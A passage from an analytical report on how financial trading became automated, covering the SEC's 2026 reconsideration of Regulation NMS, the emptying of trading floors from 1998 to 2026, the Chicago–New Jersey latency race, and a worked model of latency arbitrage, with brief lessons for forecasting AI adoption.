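Traflet and Gruver argue that high-frequency trading could not have reached its present scale under the old rules, though they do not claim that regulation was the only cause. The SEC now similarly says that Regulation NMS pushed share trading towards automation, but that the same changes might have come without it. Competition probably explains why trading became automated, while in American shares the rules strongly affected when this happened and how many separate exchanges the machines had to connect.

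This weakens AI forecasts that assume competition alone makes an industry adopt technology quickly. Instinet had competed with brokers since 1969, but change in American share trading sped up once regulators required the established firms to show better prices and stopped protecting slow quotes. A field with strong competition but rules that favour existing practitioners might adopt AI slowly, more like Nasdaq in 1985 than in 2005.

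### The SEC reconsiders

Paul Atkins, one of the two commissioners who voted against Regulation NMS in 2005, is now the SEC's chairman. The SEC held public roundtables on the order protection rule in September and December 2025, and proposed repealing the rule on 11 June 2026. All three sitting commissioners, all Republicans, voted for the proposal, while the other two seats were vacant (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*).

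The SEC argues that the rule has become a subsidy for new exchanges. Once an exchange displays a protected price, brokers in practice have to connect to it, directly or through someone else, and pay for its data. Eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006, and 17 do now. A Bank of America representative told the first roundtable that connecting to a new exchange cost the bank about $1.5 million, plus $200,000 a year to maintain. The SEC also believes the rule contributed to an arms race over speed. Commissioner Hester Peirce supported repeal and wrote in *Disorder Protection Rule* (2026) that technology had made such rules unnecessary, "if they ever were necessary".

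Citadel Securities, one of the largest automated market makers, opposes repeal. In August it told the SEC that repeal would save the industry only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026). It warned that brokers would find it easier to bypass the best prices on public exchanges, which would discourage traders from posting good prices there. It suggested protecting only exchanges that handle more than a minimum volume.

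Repeal might reduce the number of exchanges without doing much to slow the race. Brokers would still have a legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers. A Citadel Securities executive argued at the first roundtable that this duty would make it hard for firms to disconnect from small exchanges. The rule remains in force, but an SEC official expects it to end in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed (2026) in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*.

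The SEC is also revisiting other parts of Regulation NMS. In November 2026 it proposed repealing the rule that established its market-wide record of orders and trades, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported.

The minimum price step is also under review. In September 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent step for certain shares in which the one-cent minimum was keeping the spread wide, and cut the cap on trading fees from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share. The market maker who once earned $62.50 on 1,000 shares would earn $5 at half a cent. In October 2025 the SEC postponed both changes until November 2026, and in June 2026 it postponed them again until November 2027. In his *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, Atkins (2026) told the staff to review both by the end of 2026 and consider whether to change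 them.

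## How the trading floors emptied, 1998 to 2026

Bund futures, which are contracts on ten-year German government bonds, were the largest product at LIFFE, the London futures exchange. At the beginning of 1997, about 65% of trading in them took place in a pit at LIFFE. The rest took place on the screens of the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange in Frankfurt that merged with a Swiss exchange in 1998 to form Eurex. By October 1998, Eurex had more than 99.9% of the trading, according to *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005).

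### The Bund moves to Frankfurt

A group of German banks set up DTB in 1990, and it began competing with LIFFE for the Bund that November. The banks sent it their own orders, which gave it 24% of the market by 1993. London and American firms mostly stayed with LIFFE, where more people were trading, so a large order moved the price less. Pirrong roughly estimates that in June 1997 it took a buy order of about 540 contracts to push the price past the best offer in London, but fewer than 100 in Frankfurt.

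To reach LIFFE's customers, DTB made its screens available in London in March 1996 and in the United States in 1997, once the American futures regulator allowed it. By October 1997 ten American brokers were supplying 18% of its Bund volume. DTB had waived its Bund fees in September 1997, and LIFFE did the same within three weeks. When both waivers ended in December, DTB capped each user's trading fees at 4,500 marks a year, so the largest traders paid nothing for extra contracts once they reached the cap. LIFFE went back to charging 42 pence a contract.

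| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% |
| December 1997 | 60% |
| January 1998 | 43.5% |
| February 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| May 1998 | 17% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

Pirrong gives the 1997 figures and the last two. The others come from London newspaper reports: Hulse's (1998) *The end of Liffe as we know it*, Verity's (1998) *Liffe still losing ground to rival*, and the contract counts in Callaway's (1998) *Futures traders silenced by German rival*. The newspapers put LIFFE's share in summer 1997 at around 70%, slightly above Pirrong's figure.

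The fee cap mattered because the two markets were otherwise close in cost. In late 1997, crossing the spread cost about 50 cents a contract more in Frankfurt than in London, but the new tariff saved the largest traders 66 cents, leaving them about 16 cents ahead. That was a tiny part of the total cost of trading, but each trader who left made large orders harder to fill in London and easier to fill in Frankfurt, which gave the next trader a stronger reason to leave. By the summer of 1998, an order of about 35 contracts was enough to move the London price, while Frankfurt could absorb about 540.

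Breedon and Holland (1998), in the Bank of England paper *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that trading costs were similar on the floor and on the screen, and that each market contributed about equally to setting the price. But the screen was cheaper to run. The accountants Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a contract on a floor cost about three times as much in staff and equipment. Pirrong thinks DTB needed more than low costs to win Bund trading. He also credits the German banks, which kept DTB's market going for seven years until it was deep enough for a small fee cut to decide the contest.

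### LIFFE changes its mind

In July 1997 LIFFE's board called open outcry "the fairest and most efficient" system and expected it to remain the main one. In March 1998, after its share had dropped to 39%, LIFFE announced that it would build an electronic system by the end of 1999. It also cut its fee to 25 pence (Paterson, *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates*, 1998). DTB responded by offering every LIFFE member a free terminal for six months (Patterson, *Outcry over Germans' offer to Liffe members*, 1998). LIFFE's members approved electronic trading on 9 June by a majority of 98%. By then the exchange had less than a fifth of the Bund market. LIFFE made a profit of £57 million in 1997 and lost £64 million in 1998, according to *Liffe story* (2024), the Futures Industry Association's obituary of LIFFE's chairman.

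LIFFE still dominated futures on short-term European interest rates. In May 1998 a spokesperson said that these products were more complex than the Bund, and that no electronic system could reproduce the way people traded them in the pit. LIFFE added them to its own electronic system, LIFFE Connect, between 23 August and 20 September 1999, and planned to keep the pits open for several months of parallel trading. LIFFE (1999) reported that 22% of the volume in the largest contract, on the Euribor rate, traded on screen in the first week, and more than 30% by early October. On 25 October LIFFE (1999) announced that more than half of the business had already moved and that the pits for these contracts would close on 19 November.

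Garfield (1999) reported in *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close* that some floor traders accused LIFFE of rushing the closure to save money. They may have had a point, since a published closing date gives traders a reason to leave early. But more than half of trading was already electronic before the announcement. The move was also easier than the Bund's had been, because LIFFE now offered the same contract on the floor and on screen, so traders could switch without leaving its market. The last pits, for agricultural commodities, closed on 24 November 2000.

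The Paris futures exchange went electronic in 1998. Hong Kong's futures exchange closed its floor on 2 June 2000 and moved its share-index contracts to electronic trading the following Monday, according to HKEX's *Last Day of Floor Trading Marks the End of an Era* (2000).

### Chicago holds out for six years

The loss of the Bund also alarmed Chicago. In August 1998 the Board of Trade's members voted to let their bond futures trade electronically while the pits were open, and in January 1999 the Merc's members voted to lift the restriction that had limited Globex mainly to night trading. MacKenzie writes that both votes would have been unthinkable a few years earlier.

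Permission made little difference in the largest pit, which traded Eurodollar futures. Only 5.3% of Eurodollar futures traded on Globex in 2003, according to Global Custodian's *CME Eurodollar Futures Account For 50% Of CME Globex's Volume In 2004*. Globex already had 42% of the Merc's total volume that year, but most of this was in E-mini share-index contracts, which made up about 90% of Globex trading in the second quarter.

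European exchanges then began to challenge Chicago's. Eurex announced in 2003 that it would open an American exchange to compete with the Board of Trade. It rented space in the Sears Tower, lit the top of the building in its corporate colours and gave traders free coffee. LIFFE, by then part of Euronext, said it would offer electronic Eurodollar futures from 18 March 2004.

The Merc, now generally called CME, responded with a threat to its floor traders. Under a proposal that CME (2004) published in February, its board could take the two nearest-dated Eurodollar contracts off the floor unless, by 30 April, at least 25% of daytime trading in the nearest contract and 20% in the next was electronic. The shares were already about 22% and 16%, so the targets were not demanding. The exchange also cut its Globex fee for customers from 80 to 55 cents and waived fees for busy floor traders who used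 its handheld devices.

The electronic share of Eurodollar futures trading rose from 7.7% in December 2003 to 50% in June 2004, according to CME (2004), and reached 74% in November. Trading outside Globex fell from about 15.7 million contracts in December 2003 to about 6.3 million a year later.

Globex passed half of the exchange's total volume in the second quarter of 2004. Floor volume that quarter was only 1% lower than a year earlier, while Globex volume was 65% higher. Globex therefore reached a majority mostly by attracting new trading, and a pit trader who looked only at activity on the floor might not have noticed anything wrong.

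Options trading moved to screens much later. CME reported that, as of 19 August 2005, electronic trading had never made up more than 9% of a day's trading in Eurodollar options. Customers often want to trade several options as a package at a single price, and a broker could get that price from a crowd of traders on the floor more easily than from an electronic order book.

Eurex and LIFFE did not win these markets. Pirrong concludes from their failures that a newcomer can capture an established futures contract only if it controls a great many orders and the incumbent is slow to cut prices. The Chicago incumbents responded by automating. A credible threat from a rival was enough to change how people traded Eurodollars within about six months.

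### Members become shareholders

LIFFE and the Merc were membership organisations, so the people who worked on the floor had been able to vote on whether to keep it. Outside shareholders, by contrast, profit from more trading wherever it happens and lose nothing when brokers' fees fall. In 1998 LIFFE proposed to let non-members own its shares and to operate for profit. It later took investment from the private equity firm Blackstone, and Euronext bought it in 2002 for £555 million. The Merc became a company in November 2000 and was the first American financial exchange with publicly traded shares. The New York Stock Exchange followed in 2006, through its merger with Archipelago.

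Conversion probably made it easier for managers to confront the floor, but the dates suggest it was not decisive. LIFFE's members had voted for electronic trading while they still owned the exchange. More than three years after the Merc's conversion, over 90% of its Eurodollar futures still traded in the pit, which did not empty until a competitor arrived. The Merc's managers still had to put their 2004 proposal to a vote of the Class B shareholders, whose shares went with membership. MacKenzie describes one meeting of about 1,000 angry people.

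### New York's Hybrid Market

The New York Stock Exchange tried to automate while keeping its floor. An insider wrote in Markets Media that its managers had considered enlarging the floor, but this would have cost too much, and no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second. They spent more than two years building the Hybrid Market, which let customers choose immediate automatic execution, and introduced it stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007.

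Hendershott and Moulton (2011) found in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* that the New York Stock Exchange's Hybrid Market cut the time taken to fill a market order from 10 seconds to less than one. Spreads widened, however, because people posting prices now lost more to better-informed traders. Spreads had narrowed in 2003, when the exchange automated only the display of its prices. The floor had given traders some protection, because a specialist could see who was buying and take his time over a suspicious order. Pirrong found a similar advantage in London, where orders moved the price less in LIFFE's pit than on the Frankfurt screens on days of equal volume.

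The Hybrid Market did not preserve the exchange's business either. The exchange handled about 79% of the trading in its own listed shares in January 2005 and about 25% in October 2009, according to the SEC's 2010 review of share markets. Its electronic rivals were filling orders in a second or less before it could, and from 2007 brokers could ignore any price that was slow to reach. Once the exchange had automated, its prices were as accessible as its rivals', but brokers had less reason to prefer it. By mid-2007 the floor handled less than a tenth of the exchange's trading, down from more than half at the start of 1999.

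### The last pits

Chicago's futures pits stayed open for eleven years after most of the volume had left. By February 2015 the floor handled only 1% of futures volume at CME Group, the company formed when the Merc and the Board of Trade merged. CME Group (2015) set 6 July as the last day for most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York. It kept the S&P 500 futures pit open because traders in the neighbouring options pit used it to offset their risks.

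The options pits in New York closed at the end of 2016. On one day that April, customers had traded more than 200,000 crude oil options on Globex and just over 3,000 on the floor, according to Reuters' *CME Is Shutting Down Its New York Trading Floor* (2016). Chicago's remaining pits shut in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and on 4 May 2021 CME Group (2021) announced that all but one would stay shut. It also abolished the full-size S&P 500 contract and converted each open contract into five E-minis.

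| Market | Electronic trading began | Floor lost most of the volume | Floor closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFFE, Bund futures | November 1990, at DTB | January 1998 | second half of 1998, in effect |
| LIFFE, short-term interest rate futures | August 1999 | October 1999 | November 1999 |
| Hong Kong, share-index contracts | June 2000 | June 2000 | June 2000 |
| Merc, Eurodollar futures | January 1999 in pit hours | mid-2004 | July 2015 |
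| Merc, all products | June 1992 | second quarter of 2004 | 2015 to 2021, except one options pit |
| New York Stock Exchange | October 2006 (Hybrid Market) | between 1999 and 2007 | still open |

An exchange can keep an almost empty pit open for years if a few customers still want it, so a floor's closing date is a poor guide to how fast its users adopted electronic trading.

### What the surviving floors do

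The New York Stock Exchange has the best-known remaining trading floor. Market makers there oversee the auctions that set each share's opening and closing price, and floor brokers handle some large orders. When the pandemic closed the floor in March 2020, trading continued electronically. The exchange company's share of the American market fell by only 1.6 percentage points between January and late April, according to SIFMA's *NYSE Goes All Electronic*. People still handled 1% to 2% of American share trading, according to SIFMA's *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*.

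In Chicago, people still trade options face to face. The options exchange Cboe opened a new floor in 2022, where traders deal mainly in options on share indices. The pit that CME Group kept in 2021 was for options on Eurodollar futures. The interest rate behind those contracts ended in 2023, and trading moved to options linked to its replacement, SOFR.

The London Metal Exchange has Europe's last open-outcry floor, a circle of red leather benches called the Ring. Dealers meet there in short sessions to set daily prices used by the metals industry worldwide, according to AFP's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025). The exchange proposed closing the Ring in January 2021 but dropped the plan that June. Société Générale's departure in August 2024 left only seven firms, and Reuters' *LME open-outcry trade lives on as SocGen quit sparks no rush* (2024) noted that this was close to the number at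 which the exchange had said it would suspend the Ring. The exchange is still trying to move business to screens. From January 2027 it will charge less for electronic trades and almost 20% more for most trades that dealers arrange between their offices, according to Jakubowski's *LME cuts electronic trading fees but raises inter-office charges for 2027* (2026).

### How long it took

The time that electronic trading took to win half of a market ranges from about a month to more than a decade.

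| Market | Starting point | Half of volume electronic | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merc, all products | Globex opens, June 1992 | second quarter of 2004 | about 12 years |
| Bund futures | DTB's contract opens, November 1990 | January 1998 | about 7 years |
| Merc, Eurodollar futures | electronic trading allowed all day, January 1999 | June 2004 | about 5½ years |
| Bund futures | DTB's screens reach London, March 1996 | January 1998 | under 2 years |
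| Merc, Eurodollar futures | LIFFE's rival contract, March 2004 | June 2004 | 3 months |
| LIFFE, short-term interest rate futures | Euribor contract on screen, September 1999 | October 1999 | about 1 month |

The shortest lags make adoption look slightly faster than it was. Eurodollar traders had known for months that European competitors were coming, and LIFFE's customers had seen Bund futures trading leave the exchange before they could trade electronically in London. Counting from January 1998, when DTB overtook LIFFE, the switch in short-term interest rate futures took 21 months.

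The shift to screen trading took about fifteen years if it is counted from Globex in 1992 to 2007, when most trading at both the Merc and the New York Stock Exchange was on screens. It took 38 years if counted from Instinet in 1969, and ten if counted from 1997, when the SEC's Order Handling Rules took effect and the E-mini opened.

The Bund also suggests that floor traders' votes were not the only cause of the delay. DTB had no floor and no brokers to protect, and its system worked from the beginning, yet it took seven years to win half the market. Traders wanted to trade where other traders were, which slowed the move to DTB at first and then made the final shift very fast. A company deciding whether to use AI for its own paperwork does not have to wait for its competitors to move first, so its adoption need not follow the same pattern of a long wait and a sudden shift.

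### How much of the trading is automated

These lags measure when orders moved to screens, but people still typed many of those orders. The share of trading decided by programs is much harder to establish, because exchanges usually record which firm sent an order and not how the firm decided to send it.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld wrote in 2011 that algorithmic trading had grown from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to as much as 73% of American share volume in 2009, though they noted that the 73% was a press estimate for high-frequency trading alone. The consultancy Tabb Group put the high-frequency share at 61% in 2009 and 51% in 2012. The SEC wrote in January 2010 that estimates of the high-frequency share varied widely but were typically half or more. MacKenzie reports that one Chicago firm, Getco, at times accounted for a fifth of the trading in some leading stocks.

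Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the market can depend heavily on the definition. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, studied 100 European shares in May 2013 and found that the share was 24% of the value traded if it counted only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, but 43% if it counted any firm that changed or cancelled its orders quickly enough. The wider definition included the fast trading desks of investment banks, but it may also have caught some firms that were only using quick execution software.

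Estimates also differ in how they count a trade, which always has two sides. Suppose high-frequency firms are on one side of 50 trades out of 100 and on both sides of another 10. They take part in 60% of the trades but account for 70 of the 200 sides, or 35%. A newspaper could report either number as their share of the market.

Most estimates nevertheless agree that by about 2009 high-frequency firms were involved in at least half of American share trading. Start-ups had taken up high-frequency trading around 2000, so it reached that share in about ten years. Algorithmic trading as a whole took no more than about fifteen years, if programs did almost none of the trading in the mid-1990s.

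## Spending on speed: cables, microwave links and servers beside the exchange, 2007 to 2026

High-frequency firms were involved in so much of the trading that their programs usually competed mainly with one another. Under price-time priority, a firm whose order arrived a microsecond late could lose a trade as completely as one whose order arrived a second late. Firms therefore looked for ways to cut delays, above all on the route between Chicago and New Jersey.

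The Merc's matching engine is now in a data centre at Aurora, on the edge of Chicago, and the main American share exchanges keep theirs in northern New Jersey. News about the whole share market usually appears first in the price of the E-mini. When that price rises, a program in New Jersey that receives the news quickly enough can buy shares from market makers before they raise their offers.

### Where the time goes

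When the E-mini rises, the exchange publishes the new price, and the signal travels about 1,176 km to Nasdaq's data centre in Carteret, New Jersey, passing through amplifiers or repeaters on the way. There a trading firm's computer processes the message and generates an order, which crosses more cable and several network switches before it reaches the matching engine. A firm can save time by shortening the route, sending the signal through a material in which it travels faster, buying faster network equipment or speeding up the computing.

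Light travels at about 299,700 km per second in air, but only about 200,000 km per second in the glass of an ordinary optical fibre. Over a perfectly direct route, the one-way times are:

- in air, 1,176 ÷ 299,700 = 3.92 milliseconds
- in glass, 1,176 ÷ 200,000 = 5.88 milliseconds

Sending signals through air instead of glass therefore saves almost two milliseconds each way. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019) reports a trader's 2011 estimate that the quickest computer response took five microseconds. By that estimate, switching from glass to air could save a firm about 400 times as much time as making its computers respond instantly.

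### A cable overtaken within about a year

In 2007 Dan Spivey devised a hedge fund strategy that exploited small gaps between futures prices in Chicago and share prices in New York. He could not get access to the fastest line, so he set out to build a faster one, with backing from James Barksdale, the former head of the internet company Netscape. Their company, Spread Networks, was secretly laying cable by early 2009. The line opened in the summer of 2010 and cost about $300 million.

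Older cables took roundabout routes. Spread's cable ran 1,331 km from downtown Chicago to Carteret, as straight as the company could make it, and cut the round trip from as much as 16 milliseconds to about 13. Spread quoted a one-way time of 6.65 milliseconds, which is how long light takes to travel 1,331 km through glass, so better equipment could hardly improve on it.

On 22 September 2010, weeks after the cable went into service, the company AB Services filed its first application with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmission in the United States, for a chain of microwave links along the same corridor. AT&T had used microwave to carry telephone calls between New York and Chicago since 1949. Dishes on towers relay the signal in straight lines. Because the Earth curves, the towers can be at most about 70 km apart, so the route needs around 20 hops.

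Most microwave radios on sale in 2010 added tens or even thousands of microseconds at each hop. At 100 microseconds a hop, 20 hops would have added two milliseconds, cancelling the whole advantage of microwave over fibre. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, estimated that at least 13 manufacturers developed faster radios for this market within two years. They used the FCC's public records to reconstruct 15 complete routes that companies had licensed or applied for by September 2012. A company could probably build a route within six to twelve months of starting the licensing process, so the first may have been running in early 2011.

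Laughlin and his co-authors compared exchange records from 558 trading days. They measured how soon after each change in the E-mini's price orders changed in New Jersey for SPY, a fund that tracks the same share index. The first reactions came after about seven milliseconds in spring 2010 and after three to four by August 2012. Some reactions arrived sooner than light could have carried the news, which suggests that programs had learned to predict the E-mini's next move or that firms had timed orders in both places in advance. Faster links therefore explain much of the improvement, but perhaps not all.

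| Date | Link | One way (ms) | Round trip (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | best existing fibre | 7.25 to 7.95 | 14.5 to 15.9 |
| August 2010 | Spread Networks | 6.65 | 13.3 |
| April 2013 | McKay Brothers, microwave | 4.17 | 8.33 |
| March 2014 | McKay Brothers, microwave | 4.06 | 8.12 |
| Physical limit | direct route in glass | 5.88 | 11.8 |
| Physical limit | direct route in air | 3.92 | 7.85 |

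The microwave times are those the network operator McKay Brothers announced (2013) and then improved on (2014). The best round trip was still about 8.1 milliseconds in January 2015. The fibre times are for routes from downtown Chicago, which is about 60 km closer to New Jersey than Aurora, so the table slightly understates microwave's lead.

In November 2017 the network company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had cost. Fibre remained useful because it carries far more data than microwave links and works in bad weather. The 15 microwave routes together could carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, compared with thousands on a fibre route. McKay's microwave network was available only about 99% of the time in early 2013.

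### The last few microseconds

By the mid-2010s, little of the delay between the cities could still be removed. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020), in *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks*, calculated that the shortest one-way time between Aurora and Secaucus, another New Jersey data centre, fell from 4.00 milliseconds in 2013 to 3.962 in 2020. The minimum, set by the speed of light, is 3.955. They based their calculations on the positions of the towers and left out delays in the radios, so real times were a little longer.

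Firms then sought antenna sites close to the data centres. In May 2017 Bloomberg reported that an affiliate of Jump Trading, a high-frequency firm, had paid $14 million for a field across the road from the Aurora data centre. An antenna there replaced a few hundred metres of fibre and saved perhaps a microsecond. MacKenzie writes that the two competing networks had to build antennas nearby. By October 2018 the data centre's owner had put up a tower inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer to the building than any of those antennas.

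Some trading firms also use hollow-core fibre, which carries light through air. Over 300 metres it saves about half a microsecond compared with ordinary fibre.

The possible time savings are much larger over oceans. Microwave towers cannot cross the Atlantic, but shortwave signals can bounce off the upper atmosphere and come down thousands of kilometres away. Light takes 32 milliseconds to travel the distance from Chicago to London, about 6,400 km, through glass and 21 milliseconds through air. Shortwave carries very little data and depends on solar activity and the time of day, but a trader may only need to know whether a price has gone up or down.

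### Renting space beside the matching engine

Colocation, in which a firm rents space for its servers in an exchange's data centre, began before the long-distance race. Island encouraged trading firms to put servers in its building on Broad Street, even in the basement beside its own, according to a book review from the Cato Institute.

Traders told MacKenzie (*Be grateful for drizzle*, 2014) that by 2014 a rack holding 30 to 40 computers cost $1,500 to $15,000 a month. A large firm might rent a locked cage for more than $1 million a year. A firm with a cage at Aurora and one in each of the four main share-trading centres in New Jersey would have paid over $5 million a year in rent. The Merc charged another $10,000 a month for its fastest data feed. Nasdaq charged $7,500 a month for a radio link that brought prices from a rival exchange, BATS, in 105 microseconds.

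A signal takes about five nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel one metre of cable, so the position of a server within the building came to matter. The Merc coils the cables of customers closer to its computers so that every customer's cable is the same length. In *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), Deutsche Börse promises customers of its Eurex exchange that no two cables differ by more than 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds. It plans to reduce the difference further.

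Equal-length cables remove one way of buying an advantage, but every fast trader still has to pay for colocation. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which American share exchanges compete trading fees down but keep large profits from selling data feeds and colocation. Traders can often avoid Nasdaq's trading fees by trading the same share elsewhere, but only Nasdaq can sell a place beside its matching engine.

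### Chips that start the order early

Computing times fell even more sharply than travel times. MacKenzie heard of a time of five microseconds in 2011, and by 2018 it had fallen to 84 nanoseconds, according to Eurex data. Trading firms did this largely with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can configure for a single task. An ordinary processor runs a program one instruction after another, but a firm can build its trading rule into an FPGA's circuits, which can work on a message as it comes in.

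The benchmarking company STAC measured a response time of 13.9 nanoseconds on an FPGA system from AMD and Exegy in 2024, half the previous record. The test timed message handling without a real trading strategy. In 2025 Exegy's chief executive said in Global Trading's *The need for speed* that a few leading firms were operating at nine nanoseconds.

Eurex's records show how close the competition is. On 13 February 2025, the exchange's equipment alone accounted for at least 2,787 nanoseconds between a price message and the order responding to it. In the busiest products, about ten firms had total times under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own systems added no more than about 43 nanoseconds.

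Some firms save time by starting to send an order before they have finished reading the message that prompts it. A price message arrives one bit after another, and the price may come up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit. A firm can begin transmitting when the first bits arrive and complete the order only if the rest of the message makes it worthwhile. Since July 2020 Eurex has provided an address where firms can divert abandoned orders so that they never reach the matching engine.

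Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accused rivals of going further by sending streams of malformed data before any price message had arrived. Its laboratory tests suggested that this gained up to 6.4 nanoseconds and made a firm four times as likely to be first, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Celent reported that Mosaic had noticed the fastest reactions in Deutsche Börse's data drop from 20 nanoseconds to two in three years. Eurex rejected the accusation, but on 20 April 2026 it began counting such data towards its limits on network traffic. It denied that this amounted to a ban.

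Ordinary software is still much slower than these chips. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found that his own company's program took about a microsecond to update its copy of the Merc's order book, before deciding whether to trade. The Merc's feed sent at most one packet every 7.5 microseconds, so the program could keep up, though it would lose a race against an FPGA.

### Who paid and who earned

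Laughlin and colleagues estimated that Spread's cable and the microwave networks cost more than $500 million, including five years of running costs. The faster microwave networks were generally cheaper, because each extra tower added cost and delay. At $250,000 a hop, a route with 18 hops cost about $4.5 million to build and one with 81 cost about $20 million.

They also estimated what the faster links could earn. Over their 28 months of data, about 20 billion SPY shares changed hands in direct response to the E-mini. A single step in the E-mini's price was worth about 2.5 cents on a SPY share, so traders could have earned at most roughly $500 million from this one fund. That assumes they captured the full 2.5 cents on every share.

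Meanwhile, the total revenue of American high-frequency market makers fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016, by Tabb Group's estimate. Most of the fall came by 2012, for which Laughlin and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.8 billion. Daily share volume had roughly halved by then, from ten billion shares to five billion, but revenue for each share traded in the market also fell, from about 0.29 cents to 0.14 cents. The 2009 figure is uncertain, and other estimates run as high as $25 billion.

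Many competitors left or merged. Getco merged with the market maker Knight Capital in 2013, and Virtu bought the combined company in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. Firms had built 17 microwave links between Aurora and New Jersey since 2010, but MacKenzie found only three firms still competing to be fastest by 2019. Bhattacherjee and colleagues counted nine connected networks in April 2020, but several were too slow to compete for the fastest time, and one company may hold licences under several names.

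The largest surviving firms now earn far more than the whole American industry did in Tabb's figures. Jane Street had about $20.5 billion of net trading revenue in 2024, and Citadel Securities had about $9.7 billion. These totals include bonds, options and foreign markets, and much of the money comes from pricing and taking risks well, so they are poor evidence of how much firms earn from speed alone.

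### Why firms could build so quickly

Trading firms assembled most of the microwave networks from existing infrastructure. The Chicago to New Jersey routes used about 490 towers, and companies could usually rent space on them instead of building their own. An average network cost about $8 million, which a successful trading firm could pay without years of fundraising. Managers could measure to the microsecond how much time a network saved, and could soon see whether they were winning more trades.

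A faster link also carried the same messages as a slower one, so a firm could switch without retraining its staff, reorganising its work or persuading customers to change their habits. It did not have to wait for other traders, whereas London's Bund traders had waited for one another before moving to Frankfurt. But these firms had already automated their trading, so the speed race is better evidence of how fast companies upgrade a technology than of how fast they first adopt one. The closest parallel in AI is a company replacing the model in an existing product with a better one.

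Firms moved much more slowly when they needed new permission from a public authority. In 2016 two microwave companies applied to build 300-metre masts on the Kent coast, which would have saved about ten microseconds between London and Frankfurt. Dover District Council refused permission in 2017. The Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023), whose members include Jump, Virtu, Optiver and DRW, asked the FCC in April 2023 to allow private data transmission by shortwave. Radio World's *Financial traders seek permanency for shortwave data* reported in 2026 that the petition was still pending. Three firms with links to trading obtained shortwave licences in 2025, but the FCC restricted the licences to broadcasting.

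## Why the speed race did not stop: the economics of latency arbitrage

Once the surviving trading firms all had microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey, they were about equally fast again and began competing over microseconds. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim blamed the continuing race on the design of the exchanges. An exchange's matching engine handles orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so being first is profitable however fast everyone has become.

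### One signal and five firms

Suppose a share is worth $20.01 and five equally fast trading firms follow it. One of them, the quoting firm, bids $20.00 and offers 1,000 shares at $20.02. The price of a related future then jumps, and all five firms see at the same moment that the share is now worth $20.06.

The quoting firm sends a cancellation, and the other four send orders to buy at $20.02. The five messages reach the exchange almost together, but the matching engine has to put them in some order. If the cancellation comes first, the four buyers get nothing. Traders call it sniping when a buy order comes first. The firm that sent it then pays $20,020 for shares worth $20,060, and the quoting firm loses $40.

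The quoting firm is as fast and as well informed as the other four firms, but it sends one message against their four. Each message has a one in five chance of being first, so the quoting firm loses four times in five. With N equally fast firms, it loses with probability (N−1)/N. In older economic models, market makers lose money to better-informed traders, but here the market maker loses even though everyone has the same information.

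Market makers recover these losses from investors through the spread. Suppose the share's value jumps by five cents, up or down, ten times a day, and that investors trade 1,000 shares with the quoting firm 40 times a day. An investor who buys at $20.02 or sells at $20.00 pays one cent a share more than the $20.01 value, or $10 a trade. The day's results are:

- The quoting firm earns 40 × $10 = $400 from investors and loses 10 × 4/5 × $40 = $320 to snipers, so it keeps $80.
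- Each of the other four firms earns 10 × 1/5 × $40 = $80 from sniping.

All five firms earn the same, so none wants to switch roles, and the spread settles at two cents. At one cent, the quoting firm would lose $160 a day and would do better as a sniper. At four cents, it would earn $560 a day, and a rival would undercut it.

The general condition is that the number of investor trades times the cost of each equals the number of jumps times the loss from each successful snipe. In the example, 40 × $10 = 10 × $40. The number of firms, N, does not appear in this condition, so more competitors divide the money into smaller shares without making trading cheaper. With ten firms, the quoting firm would lose nine races in ten and keep $40 a day, each sniper would also earn $40, and investors would still pay $400.

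The condition also does not depend on the firms' speed. If all five react ten times faster, their messages still arrive together and investors still pay $400. The example leaves out running costs and traders with private information, both of which would widen the spread further.

### Why each firm keeps buying speed

A firm can gain a great deal by being slightly faster than its rivals. Suppose two firms split sniping profits of $10 million a year, and a faster link costs $3 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it wins every race.

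| | Firm B keeps its old link | Firm B buys the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its old link** | A earns $5m, B earns $5m | A earns nothing, B earns $7m |
| **Firm A buys the faster link** | A earns $7m, B earns nothing | A earns $2m, B earns $2m |

If B keeps its old link, A earns $7 million by buying the faster one and $5 million by not buying. If B buys, A earns $2 million by buying and nothing otherwise. A should therefore buy in either case, and so should B. Both then earn $2 million, although they would have earned $5 million each if neither had bought. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When someone invents an even faster link, the two firms face the same choice again.

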